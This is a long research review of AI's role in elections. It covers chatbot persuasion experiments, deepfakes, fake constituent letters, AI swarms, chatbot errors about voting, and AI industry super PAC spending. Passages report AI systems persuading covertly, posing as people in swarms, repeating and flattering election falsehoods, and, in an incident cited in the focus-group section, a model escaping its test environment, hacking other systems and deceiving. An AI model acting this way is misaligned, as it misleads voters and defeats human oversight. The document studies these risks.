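An average shift of 4 points on a 100-point scale doesn't show how many people changed their vote, because it could come from everyone moving a little or from a few people moving a long way. Someone who moves from 80 to 76, toward Harris, is still a Trump voter. The question about voting is more informative. The share of participants who said they would vote for Harris was 2.1 percentage points higher after they talked to the pro-Harris chatbot than before.

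Suppose a campaign in a state with a million voters got 50,000 of them to have such a conversation. At that rate, it would gain about 1,050 votes if people voted as they said they would. That would be enough to decide only a very close race. The campaign would also have to find 50,000 voters willing to take part, and the other side could do the same.

The effect also fades. Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later, and 84 percent responded. They estimate that about a third of each person's change in preference remained, based on how closely people's later changes followed their immediate ones. This method assumes that the conversation caused the immediate change, and not, for instance, that people answered more carefully the second time. A direct comparison of the two groups put the remaining gap at about a quarter of the original, too small to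 distinguish from zero. The British study provides better evidence that some of the effect lasts.

David Rand, a senior researcher on both studies, told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign ads. Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. However, participants in these studies gave a chatbot their full attention for several minutes, while an ad may last 30 seconds and reach people who are doing something else. An ad can also reach millions of people who would never agree to a conversation with a chatbot.

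Chatbots might also persuade supporters to vote. In the United States, people who talked to a chatbot on their own side rated their chance of voting 2 to 3 points higher afterward. There was no clear overall effect in Canada. Many participants had already said they were certain to vote, so their ratings could not rise.

### From paid volunteers to real voters

Hackenburg and colleagues think the most important limit on real campaigns is getting people to talk to a chatbot. Their participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for nine minutes on average, which suggests they found the conversations interesting. But they had signed up for a study, and most people have little interest in a long argument about politics with a machine. The people easiest to recruit may also be those who follow politics closely and have already decided.

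Voters may resent being approached in this way. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports a survey experiment in the United States and Britain that asked people to imagine being contacted by a campaign they disagreed with, through either a human campaigner or a chatbot. The study describes a penalty for using AI and another for trying to persuade. People may behave differently when a real message arrives, but losing goodwill with everyone a campaign contacts could easily cancel out a gain of two votes in a hundred.

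A campaign could avoid the penalty by hiding what the chatbot is for. Nature Asia (2025) reported that participants in the candidate experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the study's supplement, the researchers told participants in the American experiment beforehand that the AI was neutral and explained its real purpose only afterward. People may be more guarded with a chatbot that openly works for a candidate, so the American result may be a better guide to covert persuasion than to honest campaigning.

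Each participant in the candidate experiments talked to one chatbot and heard no rebuttal, whereas voters in a real campaign also hear from the other side. If both parties used equally good chatbots, much of the effect might cancel out, as it often does with advertising. Nothing would offset the effect if only one party had such chatbots, or if a widely used assistant leaned toward one side.

Some newer experiments measure what people do as well as what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 14,779 British adults talked to recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models tried to get people to sign a real petition without revealing this aim, while a control group chatted about neutral topics such as recycling. The researchers also measured donations. The conversations led people to act,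 which weakens the objection that chatbots only change survey answers. But signing a petition takes a few seconds, and one of the petitions was about protecting trees, which hardly anyone opposes, so signing is a much smaller step than voting against one's usual party.

Researchers also can't easily separate a chatbot's skill from the advantage of having a conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared chatbots from four companies with a human advocate on immigration, but the human appeared in a video of 30 to 60 seconds and couldn't answer questions. This comparison helps a campaign choose between chatbots and videos. To find out whether AI argues better than people, researchers would have to give a human canvasser the same few minutes with the same voters.

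### Letters from people who don't exist

AI could also affect politics without persuading any voters, by misleading officials about what the public wants. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether American state legislators would treat machine-written letters like those of real constituents. Students wrote letters on both sides of six issues, including gun control, taxes and policing. The researchers then gave these letters as examples to GPT-3, an early language model, which wrote more.

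Kreps and Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 legislators, half written by students and half by GPT-3, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. They report for Brookings that response rates to the two groups of emails differed by only 2 percent overall, and not at all on three of the six issues.

Unlike the persuasion studies, this was a field experiment on people doing their ordinary jobs. It shows that legislators' offices mostly failed to filter out text from a model that is now very old, and better models can only have made filtering harder. A reply is weak evidence of influence, because staff often answer with a standard letter, and the experiment didn't measure whether any legislator changed a vote. Even if fake letters never influence a legislator, an office that learns it can't tell them from real ones may stop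 paying attention to either, and citizens would then lose a way of being heard.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns of a more elaborate version of this threat, in which "swarms" of AI agents work together while posing as people and adapt to how real communities behave. Older networks of fake accounts tended to repeat the same message, which made them easier to spot. A swarm might instead invent 200 residents of one town, with different jobs and writing styles, who chat about football for months before they all turn against a candidate.

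Such a swarm could fake a majority and sway people who would ignore a chatbot's facts, because people often judge what is normal or acceptable by what others around them seem to think. It might also persuade real residents that they are alone in their opinion and should keep quiet.

This is an argument about what AI makes possible, not a measurement of how swarms have affected people's opinions. Schroeder and colleagues write that the impact is "not predetermined". Their warning carries some weight because the group includes Rand and Christopher Summerfield, who helped lead the British persuasion study, as well as specialists in online manipulation. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, October 2026) extended the concern to democracy and development in Africa.

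The persuasion experiments don't test the warning about AI swarms, because each participant talked with only one chatbot. Researchers could build a closed social network, fill part of it with AI personas and see whether volunteers change their views. But the volunteers couldn't check what they read with old friends or neighbors on the network, so they might be easier to fool than people in a real town. Testing a swarm on a real community would mean deceiving people who never agreed to take part.

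## AI in recent elections

At the start of 2024, commentators predicted that the United States would soon have its first AI election, according to the Brennan Center's *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI*. That January, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in which an AI copy of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The call seemed to confirm the prediction, and PBS described it as a sign that AI interference had already begun.

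Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the recording and said he wanted to warn the country about AI. Federal regulators fined him $6 million, and a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. Biden won the primary easily, even though his name wasn't on the ballot, so the call can't have changed the result.

### Was the fear overblown?

Researchers who counted the fakes of 2024 found much less than people had feared. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes that the magazine *WIRED* had collected from around the world. Half were not meant to deceive. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI newsreaders to protect themselves from their government. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that content similar to the deceptive half would have been cheap to make without AI, since a human impersonator, for example, could have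 recorded the Biden call.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, likewise found almost no evidence that AI had affected that year's European elections, according to VICE. Politicians with a large following also had little need for AI. PolitiFact gives the example of Donald Trump's repeated false claim that immigrants were entering the country illegally to vote. Such voting is extremely rare, but by October 2024 more than half of Americans said they were concerned about it.

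VICE's reassurance that AI propaganda was still too crude to matter no longer holds for images or voices. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument applies whatever the quality of the fakes. They think misinformation succeeds when people want to believe it, and that better fakes don't change what people want to believe.

A count of known fakes misses those sent in private messages and those nobody recognized as fake. It also doesn't measure their effects. A fake recording that persuaded one voter in 200 to stay at home could decide a close race, but no poll is precise enough to detect a change that small. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) that anyone who thought the danger had passed "needs to wake up".

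### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI far more in 2026 than in 2024. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, up from $50,000 in the 2024 campaign. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports these figures and adds that the project considers its total almost certainly too low because AI is hard to detect.

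The spending total doesn't show how many viewers the ads deceived. Some ads were obvious caricatures, such as one in which a Republican candidate for governor embraced Hillary Clinton. Others were realistic, such as a video from the Republican Senate committee in which James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, seemed to read out his old social media posts. He had written the posts but never recorded the video. A small label identified it as AI-generated, but many voters might have missed the label, according to The American Prospect (2026).

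No federal law governs AI in elections. Texas bans political deepfakes in the last 30 days before an election, but campaigns and outside groups were using them months earlier. Zelly Martin, a communication researcher at the University of Tampa, told PolitiFact that much of the damage may be done by the time the ban takes effect.

Talarico, one of the main targets of deepfakes, won his race on November 3. His victory is only weak evidence that the fakes had no effect, because Republicans lost many races that night and he might have won by more without the ads. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use AI in ads.

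Campaigns may keep making such ads even if the ads don't win votes. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* tentatively suggests that they are aimed less at voters than at online influencers who already support the candidate. A video that spreads among these influencers can bring in donations and followers from across the country, though few of those people can vote in a given city's mayoral race.

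The ads could also do harm by making people doubt genuine recordings, a worry experts raise in Walker's *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026). For example, a politician filmed taking a bribe could call the video a deepfake. This harm would be even harder to detect in election results, because it may help dishonest candidates of every party.

### The fake Talarico video

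The most serious known incident began on October 20, the day after early voting opened in Texas. Someone posted a video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account. The research firm Graphika and others linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblowers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. In 2024, the group had spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president.

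NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, found that Google's Gemini, Google's AI search summaries and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the accusation when asked about it the next morning. Google's search summary cited pages that didn't mention the matter. In September, Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards for the midterms.

Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's article and once directed the American government's center on foreign influence, attributes the failure to a *data void*. When a false claim is new, no reliable source has yet refuted it, so a chatbot searching the topic finds mostly the falsehood. The chatbot then presents it as an answer, which people may trust more than a stranger's post. Brandt adds that it isn't clear whether the Russian group targeted chatbots deliberately or influenced them by chance.

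A test from the summer fits this explanation. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled. Every chatbot, and Google's search summary, said the premise was false, but fact-checkers had examined the story by then. Chatbots therefore seem most likely to repeat a false story in its first day or so, which matters most just before people vote.

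The video appeared within the 30 days that the Texas ban covers, but a state misdemeanor law is unlikely to deter a group in Russia. Nobody knows how many of the 850,000 viewers lived in Texas, or how many believed it.

### Campaign chatbots

In the 2024 presidential race, Francis Suarez, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. each offered voters a chatbot version of himself. OpenAI suspended the Phillips and Kennedy chatbots, but Kennedy's came back after his campaign switched to another company's model, according to the Social Science Research Council. One AI company's rules therefore do little to limit campaigns that can buy from a competitor.

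By 2026, candidates were using AI for personalized outreach, which raised concerns about privacy and disclosure, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. Mert Bayar warns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (2026) that a chatbot may also give voters false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse. For example, a farmer might vote for a candidate because the campaign's chatbot said the candidate would protect a subsidy, even though no one in the campaign had promised that.

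Javaid's *Postmortem of AI ads* (2026) adds that during the campaign, AI companies collected data that will help them aim future ads at very narrow groups. In experiments, telling a chatbot about the person it was talking to made it only slightly more persuasive, so narrow targeting may help campaigns mainly by finding undecided voters.

Campaigns also try to influence the answers voters get about them from ordinary chatbots. Run for Something, a left-wing group, built a tool that tracks how language models describe candidates and recommends ways to change those descriptions. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation studies which sources the models cite. According to Xinhua, the center's director, Eric Wilson, told *The Atlantic*, "We're campaigning for the AI vote now."

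### Foreign influence operations

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian influence campaign. The operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to write their articles. They placed nearly 100 of the articles in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the articles seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish them.

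ChatGPT wrote the articles, but they reached readers because legitimate outlets published them. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that producing false content is rarely the hard part. Still, AI lets a small team write much more, and OpenAI can report only the operations it catches on its own service.

OpenAI had reported other campaigns earlier in the year. In August it banned Russian accounts that promoted a supposed expert community in Israel (OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026)). In June it banned accounts, probably from China, that targeted American debates about AI (OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026)). The June report deserves some caution, because OpenAI benefits if opposition to AI looks foreign. Nothing in the polls suggests that foreign accounts created the American public's concern about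 AI.

The government is also less able to help than it was in 2024. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weakening cooperation between federal agencies, states and technology companies. In Hendrix's *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center said that the main federal cybersecurity agency had stopped much of its training for election officials, and that many officials no longer trust the federal government enough to accept its help.

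### Chatbots and election conspiracy theories

Between February and August 2026 the Brennan Center tested how six popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, respond to false claims about elections. The researchers posed as people who believed such claims, using the biographies and posts of real election deniers. They asked about ideas such as rigged voting machines, mass fraud and voting by noncitizens, and kept pressing when a chatbot disagreed.

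The chatbots rejected the conspiracy theories every time. Norden had expected them to give in, because chatbots tend to agree with their users. They did flatter the researchers, for example by praising their patriotism, but still said the claims were false. Norden thinks this combination may persuade suspicious people better than blunt contradiction does.

The details were less reliable. One in three responses had a factual error and one in three had a broken link or misleading citation, with half having at least one of these problems. Many of the broken links led to federal pages that the Trump administration had taken down. In one answer, Claude correctly explained why bribing a single election worker couldn't rig an election, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

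A separate study, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), found much the same. In June it tested six models with leading questions based on false claims, and none affirmed the claims more than 4 percent of the time. Most of the claims were old and familiar, however, and the Talarico video showed that chatbots can do much worse with new ones.

### Chatbots and voting rules

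Researchers also asked chatbots practical questions, such as when to register or what identification to bring. Their error rates vary a lot.

| Test | What researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| De la Fuente and colleagues | six models about voting in ten states | 12% of English answers outdated or wrong, another 16% incomplete |
| Dewey Square Group | seven chatbots about how to vote | 13.9% outdated or wrong |
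| Kevin Greene, Princeton | chatbots and search summaries about how to vote | 5 to 8% wrong |
| Forum AI | four chatbots about elections in general | nearly 36% with at least one factual error |

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes the Dewey Square results from an NPR report. Greene's results appear in Bode and Groome's *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (2026), and Forum AI's results appear in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

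The results vary partly because the tests asked different questions. Forum AI asked about more than voting rules, and longer political answers leave more room for mistakes. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states whose rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so their figure probably overstates the national error rate. Results also varied by chatbot. In their test, GPT-5.5 gave complete and accurate answers 89 percent of the time, while Meta's Muse Spark did so 61 percent of the time and twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. In the Dewey Square test, Claude and Copilot made three-quarters of the clear errors. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of those findings.

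Some mistakes could keep a person from voting. Dewey Square judged that 5.9 percent of answers might mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Bode and Groome report that only 8 percent of American adults told the Pew Research Center they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each of them had asked one question about voting, about one adult in 200 would have received a misleading answer. But more people read AI summaries in search results, and someone who asks several questions runs a higher risk.

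Errors of this kind probably wouldn't favor one candidate much, since supporters of both parties need to know the deadline. But they may affect some voters more than others. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 71 percent of English answers were accurate and complete, but only 55 percent of Spanish ones.

### Making and recognizing fake images

The Brennan Center also tested whether AI tools would create false evidence of election fraud. Every tool produced some convincing fakes, including a picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box, a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters, and a depiction of a raid on a voter registration drive. In an earlier study, *Fake Image Factories*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate got election disinformation from image generators in 41 percent of its attempts. The two results aren't comparable, because the 41 percent is the share of attempts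 that succeeded, while the Brennan Center's result is the share of tools that produced any convincing fakes.

When the researchers showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether the images were real, most answered incorrectly, even about images they had made themselves. Some invented a story about the event or credited the picture to a real photographer. A voter who uses a chatbot to check a suspicious image could end up more convinced that it is real.

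A California law that took effect on August 2 requires companies to put hidden labels in the images their tools generate, but it doesn't require other companies' tools to be able to read them. In a later test, most chatbots didn't check for the labels (Ahmed, 2026, *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*). Norden said only Gemini used them. Gemini's performance improved as a result, and it was also clearer about what it couldn't determine.

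The researchers repeated the image test on six tools in October, and only one company had made real progress (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*). ChatGPT now responded to requests about election fraud with cartoons instead of realistic pictures. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images. Meta AI had refused in April to make a fake presidential order about mail voting, but now it produced one, with some garbled text.

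These tests show what the tools can produce on request, but they don't measure how often people make such requests or whether the results fool anybody. OpenAI's change suggests that the problem depends partly on companies' priorities, because OpenAI was able to stop making realistic fakes of this kind within months when it wanted to.

### The AI industry's campaign money

AI companies and their investors have also spent money to influence politics, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in this campaign, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

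The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national AI law that would override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and that the company gave millions more to a related nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections.

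Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote a law regulating AI and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary in June, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a candidate who shared its views. Bores said the spending had made AI a more prominent issue.

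The networks then became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Campaign finance observers told him that the industry had realized how unpopular AI had become. The industry's largest expenditure on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for senator in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won. On the same night, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

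Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, but they might well have lost anyway in a bad year for their party. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, which seems right if the aim was to win close races.

The AI industry's super PACs may have cared more about influencing lawmakers than about winning close races. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, where it could hardly affect the result but could earn goodwill from candidates who were almost certain to win and vote on AI laws. The super PACs also wanted to punish lawmakers who push for state rules, as Stan reported in July in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026). Legislators who saw what happened to Bores may decide not to write similar bills, an effect that election results would not show.

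Voters also can't always see who is paying for political campaigns. Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026)). Campaign donations are the clearest case of the AI industry using its wealth to influence the laws that govern it, though unlike deepfakes they involve no new technology.

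### Why experiments and elections seem to disagree

In experiments, a few minutes with a chatbot changed some people's voting intentions, yet nobody has found a clear effect of AI on an election result. Both can be true, mostly because few voters have such conversations. If 8 percent of voters talked to a chatbot that supported one candidate, and it won over 2 percent of them, the candidate would gain 16 votes out of every 10,000. The real number in 2026 was probably far lower, since people who used chatbots for election information mostly asked about facts, not whom to vote for.

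Most of the visible AI content in the 2026 campaigns also consisted of ads and fake videos, whereas the experiments tested persuasive chatbots that answered people's objections one by one. AI makes ads cheaper to produce, but viewers can still ignore them, and many already know whom they will vote for. Rival campaigns' efforts also partly cancel out, and the effects fade.

Effects of this size are also nearly impossible to detect in election results. Final polls often miss by several points, and results depend on the economy, the candidates and the national mood, so a shift of a fraction of a point would not stand out. A finding of "no measurable effect" could therefore mean either that there was no effect or that the effect was large enough to decide a very close race.

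A campaign could learn more about its chatbot's effect on voters by choosing at random which ones it contacts. American turnout records are public, so researchers could check whether the people contacted were more likely to vote than the others. Ballots are secret, so researchers would have to survey people afterward, or randomize whole precincts and compare vote counts, to learn whether the chatbot changed anyone's choice. Campaigns already run experiments like this on phone calls and leaflets, but they have little reason to publish results that would help their opponents.

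## Experiments and news counts comparing social concerns with extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as job loss and misinformation. Among 10,800 people, reading about extinction mostly did not make those harms seem less serious.

### Three experiments with headlines

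Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. They preregistered each study, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they couldn't pick one to suit the results.

Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the prose similar across groups.

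Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits in up to three ways. *Capability* was how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. *Likelihood* was how likely the problem was to occur within ten years. *Impact* was how significant it would be if it occurred. Someone might think that AI could crash the banking system but probably won't by 2034, and that a crash would be terrible. Study 1 asked only about capability. Hoes and Gilardi then realized that this question might mix likelihood with impact, so they asked about those two separately in Study 2 and about all three in Study 3.

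The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks effects that were still statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 10 | | | +0.31 |
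| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines about extinction made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter point on the five-point scale. They didn't make it seem less capable of causing immediate harms, and in Study 1 they made it seem slightly more capable. Even people who had just read about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to cause them.

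Participants rated the impact of existential risks and immediate harms about the same. This is odd if they took the question literally, because human extinction would be worse than any amount of bias or misinformation. They may have given both a high score on a scale that stops at 10, or they may not have pictured extinction concretely. Either way, the ratings only roughly measure how bad people think each outcome would be.

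### The result that fits least well

In Study 2, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, as critics of extinction warnings would predict. The drop was about 5 percent of the scale's length, not much smaller than the 6 to 7 percent rise in AI's perceived capability to cause existential risks.

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. With so many tests, a few results will look significant by chance, so researchers apply a stricter standard to each. The fall in Study 2 was clearly significant before this correction, but afterward its p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The fall is some evidence of distraction, but not solid evidence.

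In Study 3, the rating did not fall but rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true effect in Study 3 was between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely. Study 3 was larger, and each participant rated every statement about a type of risk, while participants in Study 2 rated only one statement.

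However, half the participants in Study 2 were British and all those in Study 3 were American, so Study 3 can't rule out an effect in Britain. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, less than 2 percent of the scale. If extinction headlines do make immediate harms seem less serious, the effect on an ordinary reader is probably small.

### What five headlines can't show

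*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that one worry about AI generally adds to another, and cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The rise in Study 1 supports the post's argument, but the rise in Study 3 was smaller and not significant after correction. The experiments are better evidence that the two worries don't compete in people's minds than that they strengthen each other.

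The experiments also can't show what happens to budgets or laws. A participant could rate every risk highly, but a legislative committee with time for one AI bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the findings are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leave open whether institutions shift their funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Grant records and legislative agendas would be better evidence on that question.

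The experiments measure the effect of a few more headlines on people who may have already seen many, not the effect of years of coverage. Participants answered after reading five headlines, and people in the control group could have seen earlier warnings. Study 1 began eight months after the extinction statement of May 2023.

### Which messages people choose

Campaigners want to know which worries about AI make people willing to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. The messages covered jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, with three on each theme. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for stronger policies on AI risk.

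The test used *maximum difference scaling*. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each message came up a little more than three times per person, or roughly 3,500 times in all.

The simplest way to score such a test is to subtract the number of times people picked a message as least compelling from the number of times they picked it as most compelling, then divide by the number of times it appeared. A message that appeared 3,500 times and was picked as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 500 times would score 20 percent. A message picked equally often as most and least compelling would score zero. Because people have to choose, they can't call everything "very important", as they often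 do on ordinary rating scales.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, which also scored the most consistently. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. One unpopular message, about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the mental health average.

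Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the success of the jobs messages partly to inflation and living costs, which made losing work feel like an immediate threat. Children's safety worries people in both parties, and focus group participants repeatedly brought up teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots. Extinction seems remote by comparison, and the researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death and have no personal experience to connect with an AI takeover. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for these psychological explanations. The result for weapons suggests that the scale of a disaster doesn't by itself put people off, since weapons of mass destruction are also a catastrophic risk but are much more familiar.

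The paper's abstract overstates the result by calling existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". In the detailed results, that theme came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to messages about inequality, which did poorly overall.

A forced choice measures only how messages compare with one another. One of the 18 would have come first even if none of them would have persuaded anyone to sign a petition, and the message in last place might still move some people who see it on its own. Participants didn't have to do anything about the issue, so the test doesn't show that the jobs messages would produce more letters to Congress. The focus groups gave a reason to doubt that they would, because people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics,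 and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A better test would send different messages to randomly chosen groups and count how many people in each contacted a representative.

Trippenbach and colleagues still want governments to reduce the risk of extinction. They recommend that campaigners start with jobs and children, then use the public pressure to win safety tests, independent audits and liability rules, which could also help prevent a catastrophe. Social concerns would then help efforts to reduce extinction risk, the reverse of what the distraction claim describes. The researchers admit that the plan could stall at narrow measures such as age limits for chatbots. Age limits might protect children but would not help control a more powerful system.

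### After a real incident

A later test suggests that messages about catastrophe work better when they describe something that has happened. The research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026 and described them in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

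In July, the script supported its warning of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The firm reports that the new script was much more persuasive and that warnings of future dangers no longer sounded like fearmongering.

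This fits a worry, raised in a discussion of The Argument's poll on salience, that it might take a crisis to make voters rank AI higher. It also partly supports Trippenbach and colleagues, who argue that people respond to concrete examples. They ran their test in 2025, before campaigners had this example to use.

The evidence is weaker than that of a proper experiment because different groups heard the two scripts and Engagious changed other things between July and August. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing, and it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. The executives' warnings may also have failed with conservatives because of who gave them.

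Engagious still advises campaigners to raise jobs, data centers, harm to children and privacy before catastrophe. Participants in July supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so people may not need to agree about extinction to support the same laws.

### How much of the news is about extinction

Researchers who counted articles found that stories about extinction were a small minority of coverage after ChatGPT's release, though many people believe they dominated the news. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* says doomsday scenarios "flooded" the media, citing *TIME*'s June 2023 cover, "The End of Humanity".

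The broadest count, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers 42,853 English-language articles on AI and related technologies, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by news outlets in 27 countries. GPT-4o identified the articles that described effects of AI and summarized each harm in a sentence, producing 47,731 statements of harm from 16,312 articles.

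Two of the researchers then sorted 1,060 of these statements by hand into categories such as economic risks, privacy and existential risks. GPT-4o labeled the rest. The table gives both results for some of the main categories.

| Category | Share of hand-labeled statements | Share of articles reporting harms |
|---|---|---|
| Economic risks, including job loss | 13.2% | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation | 9.4% | 18.5% |
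| Privacy | 6.8% | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 3.5% | 13.0% |
| Existential risks | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.7% | 1.9% |

The figure for existential risks is higher when counted by article because most articles mention several harms. A story that covers lost jobs, fake videos and human extinction counts once in each category. Economic risks appeared in three and a half times as many articles as existential risks. The 7.2 percent leaves out articles that mentioned no harms. When those are included, fewer than 3 percent of articles mentioned existential risk.

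GPT-4o probably overcounted existential risks somewhat. In the hand-labeled sample it found 95 percent of them, but a quarter of the statements it put in that category belonged elsewhere. The instructions printed in the paper may have contributed, because they define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI, apparently a copying mistake, though the model seems to have relied mostly on the category's name.

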